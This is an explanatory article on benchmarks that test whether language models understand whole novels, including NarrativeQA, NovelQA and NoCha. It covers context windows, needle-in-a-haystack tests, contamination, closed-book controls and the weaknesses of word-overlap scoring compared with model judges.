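# Testing whether language models understand whole novels: what NarrativeQA, NoCha, DetectiveQA and NovelHopQA measure and where they mislead

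## What a whole-novel test asks of a model and how answers are scored

Whole-novel tests measure how well a language model understands a long story. A tester gives the model the text of a book, or a very long stretch of one, asks questions about it, and compares the replies with answers that people settled on beforehand. A fixed set of such questions, with a rule for scoring them, is called a benchmark. NarrativeQA takes its questions from plot summaries. NovelQA uses famous novels, NoCha uses mostly recent ones, and DetectiveQA tests understanding of the clues in detective fiction. NovelHopQA varies how many facts the model has to combine, PRELUDE tests whether it can tell if an invented back-story fits the book, and SagaScale compares reading a whole novel with searching it.

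A right answer on a whole-novel test doesn't prove that the model read the novel. The book, or essays about it, may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The wording of the question may also give the answer away. A shortcut is any way to reach the right answer without understanding the supplied text, and much of the work in designing these benchmarks goes into preventing shortcuts.

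### Tokens, context windows and the length of a novel

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, whose 67 books fit this rule well. They average 127,324 tokens and 98,587 words, or 0.77 words per token. The shortest has 49,156 tokens and the longest 336,288.

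A context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* page describes it as a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. The distinction matters a lot for novels because the same book can be in both the context window and the training data.

In 2024 many context windows stopped at 128,000 tokens, just enough for an average NoCha book and far too little for the longest. By autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took up to 922,000 tokens of input, about seven average NoCha novels, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a window of a million tokens. Fitting a novel into the window is no longer the obstacle, but a model may still use the text poorly. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

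### The needle in the haystack

The best-known and simplest test of a long context window is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt ran on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in November 2023. According to the software's PyPI page, *Needle In A Haystack*, the tester puts a random statement (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it, then repeats this with different needle depths and haystack lengths.

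Models soon did this almost perfectly. Google Cloud's *Long context* guide advertises retrieval above 99% for Gemini. The needle is easy to find for reasons that have little to do with reading, so a high score doesn't show that a model reads a million tokens with care. Karpinska and colleagues point out that the evidence is never longer or more complex than the needle, that the needle stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that nobody needs to do this task in real life.

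A model can also find the needle more easily when it shares words with the question. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle is a sentence about the best writing tip from a college classmate, so a model can find it by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the matching words in *NOLIMA*. For example, the needle might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models they tested fell below half of their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%.

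Chroma tested 18 models from mid-2025, keeping the question and the passage that answered it fixed while lengthening the surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the passage was less similar to the question. Adding one passage that resembled the answer but was wrong lowered accuracy further. Novels contain many such passages because the same characters repeatedly meet, quarrel and reconcile in the same places.

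One response was to build harder artificial tests. *RULER*, by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), added tasks with several needles, tasks that ask for the most frequent words in a long list, and ordinary questions buried among irrelevant paragraphs. In another task, variable tracking, the text gives X1 the value 12345 in one place, gives X2 the value of X1 in another, and later gives X3 the value of X2. The model must list every variable that equals 12345. All 17 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but at that length only half scored above a modest threshold, set by the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, on 4,000 tokens. The tested models are now outdated, but the distinction between the length a model accepts and the length it can work with remains useful.

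RULER has advantages over a novel because the tester controls the length exactly and a model can't have memorised a random number. But it has no characters who want things, lie or change their minds. GPT-4 Turbo found every needle in the plain needle-in-a-haystack test and scored 81.2% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, but it scored 40.2% on NoCha, which gives credit only when a model correctly labels both a true claim and its false counterpart. Gaps of this size are the main argument for testing on natural stories.

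### What there is to understand in a story

Research on human readers helps make "understanding a novel" specific enough to score. *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) draws on an account from psychology in which readers track each event's time, place, characters, causes in earlier events and bearing on the protagonist's goals, and update their understanding as the story moves on. Each of these five aspects yields questions whose answers one can check against the book.

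*NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) has the most systematic list of aspects of narrative understanding. It draws fifty aspects from literary theory, gives a sample question for each, and surveys 78 existing benchmarks to show which aspects they test.

| Aspect | Sample question | Would readers agree on the answer? | Open benchmarks matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | What happened? | Mostly | 0 |
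| Causes | What caused this event? | Not always | 0 |
| Motives | What motivates this character? | Not always | 4 |
| Order in time | Does this scene come before or after? | Yes | 4 |
| Point of view | Who is telling? | Yes | 0 |
| Surprise | Is key information suddenly revealed? | Not always | 0 |

The table has no separate row for what a character knows, although many plots depend on it, as when the reader knows that a letter is forged and the heroine doesn't. Hamilton and colleagues come closest under motives, where they place several tests of "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe.

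By their estimate, existing benchmarks cover about 27% of the fifty aspects. This could be too low, because they could match only the 39 benchmarks with open data. Most of NoCha's data, for example, is kept private so that developers can't train on it. None of the seven whole-novel benchmarks is among the 34 that they matched. The estimate could also be too high, because it generously counts a dataset of book covers towards "genre". The gap in coverage of events and causes is harder to explain away, since these are what most people would mean by following a plot.

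Writing a good question about a whole book requires reading all of it, and Sang and colleagues observe that most question sets therefore stick to short stories or local snippets. Even when a model is given a whole novel, the amount of text needed to settle a question, called its evidence scope, can be a sentence or two, one passage, or the entire book.

Scoring also limits which questions a test can use. All but two of the benchmarks that Hamilton and colleagues examined assume a single correct answer, which suits a question about the order of two scenes better than one about why a marriage failed. Designers of whole-novel tests have to choose questions on which careful readers agree, and this excludes some of what makes novels worth reading.

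### Answer formats and what guessing earns

Replies come in three formats. In a free answer the model writes its own words. In multiple choice it picks from a short list of options, and with a true/false claim it only has to accept or reject a statement. The usual score for the last two is plain accuracy:

plain accuracy = questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked

Pure guessing earns close to nothing on free answers, 25% on questions with four options, and 50% on single true/false claims. (Scoring claims in pairs, as NoCha does, brings the last figure down to 25%.) So the same score can mean quite different things. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with *k* options each. Its expected accuracy is

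*p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ *k*

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% means the model knew 60% of the answers if there were four options, but only 40% if the choice was true or false. This correction somewhat overstates what the model knows because it assumes blind guesses, and few are. A model that can rule out two silly options out of four, with or without the book, has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Hamilton and colleagues report that researchers increasingly regard multiple choice as an unreliable measure of comprehension.

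Free answers avoid the guessing problem but are harder to grade. If the reference answer is "her brother" and the model writes "Tom", the grader has to know that Tom is the brother. Early work counted the words that the two answers shared. The common alternative today is a model judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the reply and decides whether the reply is right. Chroma used GPT-4.1 this way. The judge's mistakes affect the reported score, so how much to trust a judge depends on how closely it agrees with human graders.

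### Retrieval recall: present is not the same as used

Some benchmarks also mark the passages that suffice to answer each question. These passages are the gold evidence. They make it possible to score the search for evidence separately from the answer:

retrieval recall = gold passages brought up ÷ all gold passages

A search step may select the passages for the model (the retrieval setting), or the model may cite in its reasoning the passages it relied on.

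In a made-up mystery, the question is who opened a locked desk, and four passages settle it. The desk has only one key; in chapter 3 the owner gives the key to his sister; in chapter 12 she loses it to the doctor at cards; in chapter 20 the maid finds the desk open. A search for "desk", "key" and "open" finds three of the four passages but misses the card game, where the author wrote only that she "staked what was in her pocket". Recall is fairly high, at 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, but a model given only those three passages will wrongly answer that the sister opened the desk.

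Average recall can hide how often a search step misses some of the evidence a question needs. If a question needs four gold passages and the search finds each with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others, it finds all four only about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Recall also depends on what counts as a match. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026), a study of long-novel questions, counts a stored piece of evidence as overlapping the gold evidence if the two share a run of at least eight characters. That rule is easy to check, but a short shared phrase doesn't guarantee that the stored piece includes the decisive sentence.

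Giving a model the entire book makes recall 1 by construction, but that does not show that the model can use what it was given. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this gap in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models normally solve, put a long filler text between the facts and the question, and asked the models in a separate run to recite the facts word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited the facts exactly in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%.

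Even blank filler could lower performance. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model gives 146 at once. With 25,000 blank spaces inserted before the question, it works out that x2 is 100 but then says it can't find x3 because it has no value for x2. The effect varied a lot between models: GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points with blank filler, and Gemini improved on one of the four tasks. The size of the effect is specific to particular models from 2024, but whatever its size, recall shows only that the evidence was available to the model, not that the model used it.

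### Three runs and the differences between them

To find out where a score comes from, researchers run the same model on the same questions with different amounts of text. Three runs do most of the work:

- The closed-book control supplies the question, and any answer options, without a word of the book.
- The gold-evidence run supplies only the passages marked as sufficient.
- The full-book run supplies the whole novel, or the whole long excerpt.

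Suppose a model scores 30% closed-book, 90% with gold evidence and 60% with the full book, on questions with four options. The closed-book score is five points above blind guessing, so memory and giveaway wording contribute a little. The model gains 60 points when given the evidence directly, but only 30 when given the full book. It loses the other 30 because of the book's length. Either it failed to find the passages, or it found them but handled them worse among 127,000 other tokens, as one would expect from Du's experiments. The last 10 points, from 90 to 100, reflect faulty reasoning or faulty questions, since a model given gold evidence has no need to search and no clutter to ignore. Such a remainder is normal. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), which tests questions about company documents, no model was perfect even when given exactly the right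 evidence.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turns the comparison into a single fraction:

share recovered = (full book − closed-book) ÷ (gold evidence − closed-book)

Here it is 30 ÷ 60, or one half. Xia argues for running all the conditions because any one of them misleads on its own. Two models may both score 0.60 with the full text, while one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50. A leaderboard would rank them equally, though reading the text raised the second model's score by only 0.10.

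None of these subtractions is fully reliable. Xia stresses that the gold-evidence score is a reference point, not an upper limit, because the marked passages may omit a nickname or a neighbouring sentence that the full text contains. A model can then score higher with the full book than with the marked passages alone. If gold evidence brings no gain over the closed-book control, the fraction is meaningless.

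The closed-book control can miss what a model has memorized, especially for famous novels. A model may fail to recall a scene from the question alone but recall it after reading the opening chapters, so some of the apparent gain from reading may come from recall. For its harder subset, *Beyond Linear Context* discards every question that the model answers correctly closed-book, but this doesn't solve the problem. It also removes lucky guesses along with remembered answers, so the closed-book score on the remaining questions is zero by construction, even though a model guessing afresh among four options would get about a quarter right.

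For some questions, the gold-evidence run isn't useful. If settling a claim takes the whole novel, the gold evidence is the whole novel, so the second and third runs no longer differ.

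## NarrativeQA: questions written from plot summaries

NarrativeQA is the oldest of the seven benchmarks and still one of the most widely used. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, built it because models could pass earlier reading tests without much reading. Their writers usually had a passage in front of them, so the questions tended to concern a single sentence and reuse its words. A model could answer by copying a phrase from the sentence that most resembled the question. To prevent this, Kočiský and colleagues never showed their question writers the book.

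### How the questions were made

Kočiský and colleagues collected about 1,570 stories, half of them books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books, and half film scripts. They paired each story with its Wikipedia plot summary and hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker read a summary and wrote ten questions with answers, imagining a test for students who had read the full story but not the summary. Workers had to use their own words, and the website blocked copying. Workers also answered existing questions from the summary, which gave each question a second reference answer, and judged only 2.3% of the questions unanswerable. The dataset contains 46,765 question-answer pairs, about 30 per story.

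The average story has about 60,000 tokens and the average summary about 650, so a sentence in the summary may cover a whole chapter. This makes it harder to copy answers from the story. For example, one question about the film *Ghostbusters II* is how Oscar is related to Dana, and the reference answer is "her son". The summary states that Dana has had a son, Oscar. In the matching scene of the script, a man makes faces at a baby, calls him Oscar and tells Dana that's a good-looking kid she's got. The word "son" doesn't appear in the scene, so a model has to infer the relationship.

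Copying answers became harder but was still possible. About 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary, and about 30% in the full story. Many of these are names. In a sample of 300 questions, 31% asked for a person.

The amount of text a question requires also varies. Kočiský and colleagues looked closely at three film scripts and found that most questions required reading several paragraphs, and some required passages far apart. In *Jacob's Ladder*, for example, an attacker stabs Jacob with a bayonet early on, but only at the end does the script reveal that the wound killed him. Other questions are easier than they look. One asks in what year a man named Rogers woke from his long sleep. The answer is 2419, and the story is called *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*

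### What a plot summary leaves out

Writing questions from summaries takes little time, which helps with a problem Sang and colleagues described: few question writers have time to read a whole book. But the writers can't ask about anything the summary omits. A summary about one-ninetieth of the story's length keeps the main events and characters but drops most minor characters, most conversations and most of the small clues that let a reader work things out. In the made-up mystery of the locked desk, a summary would probably mention that the doctor opened it but skip the card game at which he won the key.

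Later studies of the questions found this bias. *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) concluded that questions about events dominate the benchmark. *TVShowGuess* (2022), which introduced a test of how well models understand characters, reports that few NarrativeQA questions are about character. Even the "who" questions mostly ask who took part in an event or who said something, so they test understanding of plot. *TVShowGuess* also argues that the questions require little reasoning, because the facts in a plot summary are usually explicit somewhere in the story. The main difficulty is connecting a broad description, such as "she rejects him", with the detailed scene it summarizes.

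The questions are still useful, because someone who can't answer them hasn't followed the plot. A good score is evidence of understanding the plot, but only weak evidence of understanding motive, irony or what one character knows about another.

Language models may also be able to answer the questions without reading the books, a problem that mattered little in 2017. Models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so they may have memorised the summaries from which the workers wrote the questions. Many of the books are classics, which models may also know from other sources.

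Some researchers test models on NarrativeQA without giving them the book. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, supplies only the summary and asks one question per story. This tests whether a model understands a page or two of text, so a NarrativeQA score means little unless you know which text the model received.

### Scoring answers by the words they share

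NarrativeQA asks for free answers, and Kočiský and colleagues graded them by counting words shared with the reference answers. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common word sequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, then

ROUGE-L = 2*L* ÷ (words in the reply + words in the reference)

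This is the average (harmonic mean) of the share of the reply's words that belong to the common sequence and the share of the reference's words that do. Some versions give the second share more weight. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

In the *Ghostbusters II* item, the reference is "her son". If a model answers "Oscar is Dana's son", the only shared word is "son", so the answer scores 2 ÷ (4 + 2), or about 0.33. If another model answers "her brother", the only shared word is "her", and the answer scores 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.5. The wrong answer scores higher because it shares just as many words with the reference and is shorter.

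A thorough answer can score even lower. *LitSeg* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about Anthony Trollope's *Barchester Towers*: what does Mrs Bold do when Mr Slope proposes? The reference answer is "She slaps him." One system replied in 22 words that she rejects him, corrects the way he addresses her and finally slaps him. All three reference words appear in order, but the reply scores only 6 ÷ 25, or 0.24, while the wrong answer "She kisses him" would score 0.67.

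Researchers have used several other measures on NarrativeQA, and most have the same weakness:

- Exact match gives credit only if the reply and the reference are identical, usually after removing capitals and punctuation.
- F1 uses the same formula as ROUGE-L but counts all shared words, whatever their order. If the reference is "the captain shot the doctor", the reply "the doctor shot the captain" gets a perfect F1 of 1, though its ROUGE-L is 0.6.
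- BLEU-1 is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, with a penalty for replies that are too short. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, which suits translated paragraphs better than an answer like "her son".
- METEOR also matches words with the same stem and synonyms, so "slapped" can match "slaps".

A second reference answer helps when its wording differs from the first. If the second reference were "Oscar is her son", the reply "Oscar is Dana's son" would score 0.75 against it. But NarrativeQA's two references are often nearly identical.

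### The 2017 results

The models of 2017 couldn't take in a whole book. Kočiský and colleagues therefore split each story into chunks of 200 words, used the question to search for the most relevant ones, and passed those to a small neural network. They also set an easier task, in which the model didn't have to write an answer and only had to rank the answers to all the questions on the same story, about 30 of them. If the right answer comes in place *r*, the model earns 1/*r*, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all questions:

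mean reciprocal rank = sum of 1/*r* over all questions ÷ number of questions

With 30 candidates in random order, the expected score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30) ÷ 30, or 0.133, which matches the figure Kočiský and colleagues report.

| What the model received | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random ranking) | 0.133 |
| The question alone | 0.202 |
| The question and chunks of the story | 0.179 at best |
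| The question and the summary | 0.259 |

The model given only the question beat the one also given parts of the story. The question-only model had trained on about 32,700 question-answer pairs from other stories, so it could learn that "where" calls for a place and "who" for a person. Only a few of the 30 candidate answers are places, so ranking those first for a "where" question beats chance without any information about the plot. The model couldn't have relied on famous characters' names, because Kočiský and colleagues had replaced names with numbered markers and kept reshuffling the numbers.

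The comparison shows that in 2017 a reading model could score well above chance on this task by exploiting the form of the question, and that the retrieved text didn't visibly help. It doesn't prove that the story chunks did harm, because the two models had different designs. On ROUGE-L the model with story chunks was slightly ahead, at 14.0 against 13.2 out of 100. A third model, which could only copy a phrase from its input, scored 36.3 with the summary and 6.2 with pieces of the story, so the attempt to defeat copying had worked, at least against the models of the day.

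Kočiský and colleagues write that humans solve the tasks easily, and they list a human ROUGE-L of 57.0 beside the results on full stories. They calculated this score by comparing the two reference answers to each question, both written by people who had read the summary rather than the book or script. It therefore measures how similarly two people word an answer after reading the same summary. Someone who had read the novel might do better or worse, and NarrativeQA has no data on this.

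The human score of 57 is also oddly low for questions that people supposedly find easy. Much of the missing 43 points must come from differences in wording. In another test that supports this, Kočiský and colleagues had a program search the summary for the phrase most similar to the correct answer and of the same length. The program, called an "oracle" because it is given the answer, understands nothing, yet it scored 59.9, slightly above the humans. It scored 49.9 when it searched the full story instead. The oracle did have one advantage, since it could match either of two reference answers while each human answer was compared with only one. Still, a model that scores above 57 on NarrativeQA hasn't surpassed human readers in any useful sense.

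Scores rose slowly after that. Mou and colleagues improved the best published ROUGE-L by about 7 points in 2021. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) tested early chatbots on 200 NarrativeQA questions and measured F1. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 23.6 with the text and 4.7 without it, so most of its score depended on the text. But Llama 2 7B scored 18.7 with a window of only 4,000 tokens, about a sixth of the average story in that test. Bai and colleagues cut out the middle of each story to make it fit. A model given so little of the story shouldn't score so close to one given four times as much, unless the questions or the scoring are at fault.

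### Repairing the questions

Both were at fault, according to Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*. They checked NarrativeQA's test set, which has 355 stories and 10,557 questions, and built a cleaner version restricted to prose narratives. They first dropped the films, leaving 177 books. They then removed 20 plays, 11 texts that weren't narratives, and 8 books paired with summaries of different works, for which reading the book couldn't supply the expected answers. That left 138 books with 4,223 questions. Finally, they stripped out web code, licence text and other clutter, about 3,000 tokens per book.

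The questions had problems too. Two of the researchers reviewed 583 of them from 20 books. One judged 80% of the original questions acceptable and the other 85%, and they rejected between 13% and 25% of the reference answers. Some faults were only typing errors, but others made a question impossible to answer correctly. One question was about why a new ship came from Liverpool, but the summary mentions a new crew, not a new ship. Another was about how the heroine Zuleika leaves Oxford, and one of its two reference answers, "All of the undergraduate students," doesn't answer it.

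Checking every question by hand would have taken too long, so Bonomo and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, compare each question and answer with the summary and rewrite the faulty ones. It changed 1,608 items, or 38%, though many of the changes were harmless rewordings. The researchers inspected 176 of the changed items. About 95% were correct when Claude had changed only the question or only the answers, but only 65% were correct when it had changed both, so they removed all 308 items where both had changed. They also removed 130 duplicates, which left 3,785 questions, a little over a third of the original number.

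Bonomo and colleagues take the higher scores on the repaired set as a sign that it contains less noise, but the evidence is mixed. On the 138 books, the repairs raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's ROUGE-L from 21.7 to 25.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's barely moved, from 22.9 to 23.0. Claude's exact-match score more than tripled, while Gemini's fell. Claude wrote the corrections, so its scores may also have risen because the new reference answers sound more like Claude.

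The repairs also leave the original bias in place, because the clean-up rules define a good question as one a reader can answer from the summary alone. Any mistakes and omissions in the summary therefore remain. Zhang and colleagues examined LiteraryQA and GutenQA, another set of questions on Project Gutenberg books, and still found ambiguous questions, incomplete answers and reference answers that take a character's words at face value. In one item, a man named Pierre asks for an outlaw named McGurk. According to the reference answer, Pierre has a message for McGurk, but in the story the message is a pretext and Pierre has come to shoot him. A model that gave Pierre's real reason could lose marks.

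### Which scores agree with human graders

Bonomo and colleagues also tested the scoring methods. They collected answers from seven models to 500 questions from the original NarrativeQA and 500 from LiteraryQA, 7,000 answers in all. Two of the researchers graded every answer from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (equivalent to a reference). They checked whether each automatic method ranked the seven models in the same order as the human grades did.

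They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Seven models make 21 pairs, and for each pair one checks whether the method and the humans prefer the same model:

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. A tau of 0.44 means that about 72% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

| Scoring method | Original NarrativeQA | LiteraryQA | LiteraryQA, with the summary |
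|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.06 | – |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 | – |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.44 | – |
| BERTScore | −0.05 | 0.07 | – |
| Prometheus 2 7B as judge | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

BERTScore uses a neural network to compare the meanings of two texts, and Prometheus 2 is a small open model trained for grading. In the last column, the judge and the human graders also had the plot summary, so they could accept a correct answer that neither reference contains.

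ROUGE-L, F1 and exact match ranked the models almost at random. Cleaning the questions hardly improved these rankings, so faulty questions weren't the main problem. METEOR did much better on the cleaned set, and model judges did best when they had the summary.

The finer differences in the table are less certain because they rest on only seven models. The 95% confidence interval for Prometheus with the summary runs from 0.33 to 0.98, and for ROUGE-L on LiteraryQA from −0.24 to 0.39, so we can't tell which judge is best. Bonomo and colleagues also write that every judge, given only the reference answers, agreed better with humans on the cleaned questions, but GPT-4.1's tau fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. With the summary, Claude's fell too, from 0.58 to 0.52.

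The choice of method makes a big difference to the results. These are the scores of the seven models on LiteraryQA with the whole book as input, cut short where it didn't fit:

| Model | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Judge's grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExtLong-8B | 0.416 | 0.362 | 2.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.390 | 0.367 | 2.98 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.337 | 0.385 | 3.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.330 | 0.363 | 3.12 |
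| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.312 | 0.331 | 2.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.299 | 3.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.230 | 0.283 | 2.86 |

NExtLong ranks first by ROUGE-L but narrowly last according to the judge (Prometheus 2, grading a sample of the answers), while Claude ranks second to last by ROUGE-L and first according to the judge. Differences in answer length probably explain much of this reversal. NExtLong scored 20% and Claude 4% on exact match, which rewards bare answers, and Bonomo and colleagues found that ROUGE-L drops sharply when an answer and its reference differ in length. All seven are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, so their grades, which are close to "partially correct", are out of date.

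### NarrativeQA in 2026

Researchers still use NarrativeQA but don't agree on how to score it. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used ROUGE-L to test whether a model can store a document in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights. The results give a rough idea of what contamination could do to this benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.1 with no text and 33.8 with the full text. With a LoRA trained on the material, it scored 27.1 with no text in its context window, so the LoRA produced about two thirds of the gain that came from reading the full text. For Qwen3-8B, the share was one half. Some of this gain may come from learning to answer briefly, which ROUGE-L rewards.

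The untrained Llama's ROUGE-L of 13.1 is almost the same as the 13.2 that the question-only network scored in 2017. The two tests differ in their details, but a score in the low teens evidently requires no knowledge of the story.

*SAG* (2026), a paper on a new search system, reports exact match and F1 on 293 NarrativeQA questions. The new system's F1 was 31.9, against 22.9 for a rival. Both systems passed their search results to the same language model, so the answers were probably similar in style, which makes F1 less misleading here than in a comparison between different models. Zhang and colleagues reported four word-matching scores and answer accuracy on LiteraryQA. Their best system reached 45% accuracy with a ROUGE-L of only 0.26.

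*Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) reports some of the newest LiteraryQA results, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge. Given as much of the book as fit in the context window, a smaller Qwen3 model answered 56.5% of the questions correctly and a larger one 60.2%. When the models could consult a plot outline and look up scenes, they reached 59.5% and 69.2%. Both are open models from 2025, so current systems may score higher. The scores also depend on the reference answers, because the judge marked a reply correct only if it matched one of them. Bonomo and colleagues found only moderate agreement between model judges and people in this setting, though their judges were older models.

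## NovelQA: famous novels that models already know

NarrativeQA's question writers saw only a plot summary, so they couldn't ask about anything it left out. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by hiring people who had already read the books, most of them students of English literature. They chose novels they knew well and typically wrote 20 to 30 questions on each. Since nobody had to read a long book for the first time, all 2,305 questions cost only about $3,500. NovelQA's main weakness is that the novels literature students know well tend to be familiar to language models too.

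### The questions

NovelQA covers 89 novels in English. Sixty-five are out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, and the researchers bought the other 24. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens, over three times the length of the average NarrativeQA story.

For about half the questions, the writers filled in templates such as "How many times has this character done this?" In the first version of the paper, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) say they designed the templates after testing what GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 got wrong, both in reading long texts and in remembering novels. Both models struggled with information spread over several chapters and with details that don't matter to the main theme, so the templates concentrate on those. For the other half, the writers could ask any difficult question they liked. The researchers checked everything and discarded about a fifth.

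Each question has a difficulty label:

- Single-hop questions (42.8%) need one passage. For example, what does the Colonel say he smoked in McQueen's compartment in *Murder on the Orient Express*?
- Multi-hop questions (35.0%) need several separate pieces of text, each of which counts as a hop. For example, how many times does Kitty kiss Walter in *The Painted Veil*?
- Detail questions (22.2%) need only a sentence or two, but about something too minor to affect the plot. For example, how many candles does Madame Magloire light for the bishop's last dinner with Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*?

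Every question has a multiple-choice and a free-answer version. GPT-4 wrote the three wrong options, which the researchers checked, and it also graded the free answers. On a sample of 800 answers, its grades agreed closely with those of two human graders. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. NovelQA's answers are easier to grade than NarrativeQA's because they are mostly short facts and GPT-4 also had the evidence from the novel.

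### Results with the book

The best model that Wang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, answered 77.9% of the multiple-choice questions and 62.3% of the free-answer questions correctly. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 71.8% and 46.9%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 69.4% and 51.5%. Human readers scored 97% and 90% on 100 questions from five novels, but they had already read the novels, so they could also rely on memory. They attempted the free-answer versions before seeing the multiple-choice options.

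The free-answer scores varied a lot with what the question was about:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 591 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Character | 422 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Setting | 264 | 57.4 | 61.1 |
| Relationships | 165 | 41.7 | 35.6 |
| Meaning | 366 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| How many times | 463 | 21.2 | 17.1 |
| Range of years or places | 34 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

Counting was one of the biggest weaknesses. Counting questions make up 57% of the multi-hop group, so they account for much of GPT-4's low multi-hop score of 32.8%, compared with 52.5% on multi-hop questions about plot. The overall multi-hop score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can connect distant events. Karpinska and colleagues object that counting how often someone jumps off something doesn't require reasoning about what the text leaves implicit.

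Models' low scores on NovelQA's meaning questions may reflect trouble finding passages rather than the difficulty with abstract ideas that Wang and colleagues infer. GPT-4 correctly answered 57% of the single-hop meaning questions and 62% of the multi-hop ones, but only 13% of the detail ones. Many of the detail questions probably came from a template that paraphrases a sentence and asks which chapter contains it. A model could fail at this kind of search and still understand the novel's metaphors.

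GPT-4 also made some mistakes because it never received the relevant text. Its context window held only 128,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off the ends of longer novels, which removed about 18% of the evidence. When asked who Percy Grimm is in William Faulkner's *Light in August*, GPT-4 replied that he doesn't appear in the novel. The paper lists this as an overlooked detail, but Grimm enters late in a long book, so he may appear only in the part that was cut.

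### Results without the book

Wang and colleagues also ran a closed-book control, giving the models the title and the questions but no text. GPT-4 answered 60.94% of the multiple-choice questions and 34.30% of the free-answer questions correctly, and Claude 2.1, also a 2023 model, answered 51.77% and 22.36%. GPT-4's closed-book results were 85% of its full-book multiple-choice score and 73% of its full-book free-answer score.

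Comparing the two formats gives a rough idea of where the closed-book scores come from. Suppose a model knows only the answers it can produce in its own words and guesses randomly among the four options on the rest. GPT-4 would then score 34.3 points from knowledge and 16.4 from luck (a quarter of the remaining 65.7), for a total of 50.7. Its actual multiple-choice score was about ten points higher.

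| Model | Free answers right | Blind guesses on the rest | Unexplained | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 16.4 | 10.2 | 60.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 10.0 | 51.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | 14.1 | 21.5 | −2.0 | 33.6 |

The unexplained ten points could come from partial memory, as when a model can't recall a name but recognises it in a list, or from wrong options that are easy to rule out. InternLM2 7B, a small open model, did no better than this calculation predicts, so the wrong options aren't obvious to every model. Partial memory is therefore the more likely explanation for the other two models, though stronger models may also be better at spotting wrong options.

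Even the free-form answers don't come purely from memory. A fifth of all the questions ask for a count, and a model can guess that something happened once or twice. NovelQA also put all the questions about a novel into one prompt, about 26 on average, so one question could contain a hint for another.

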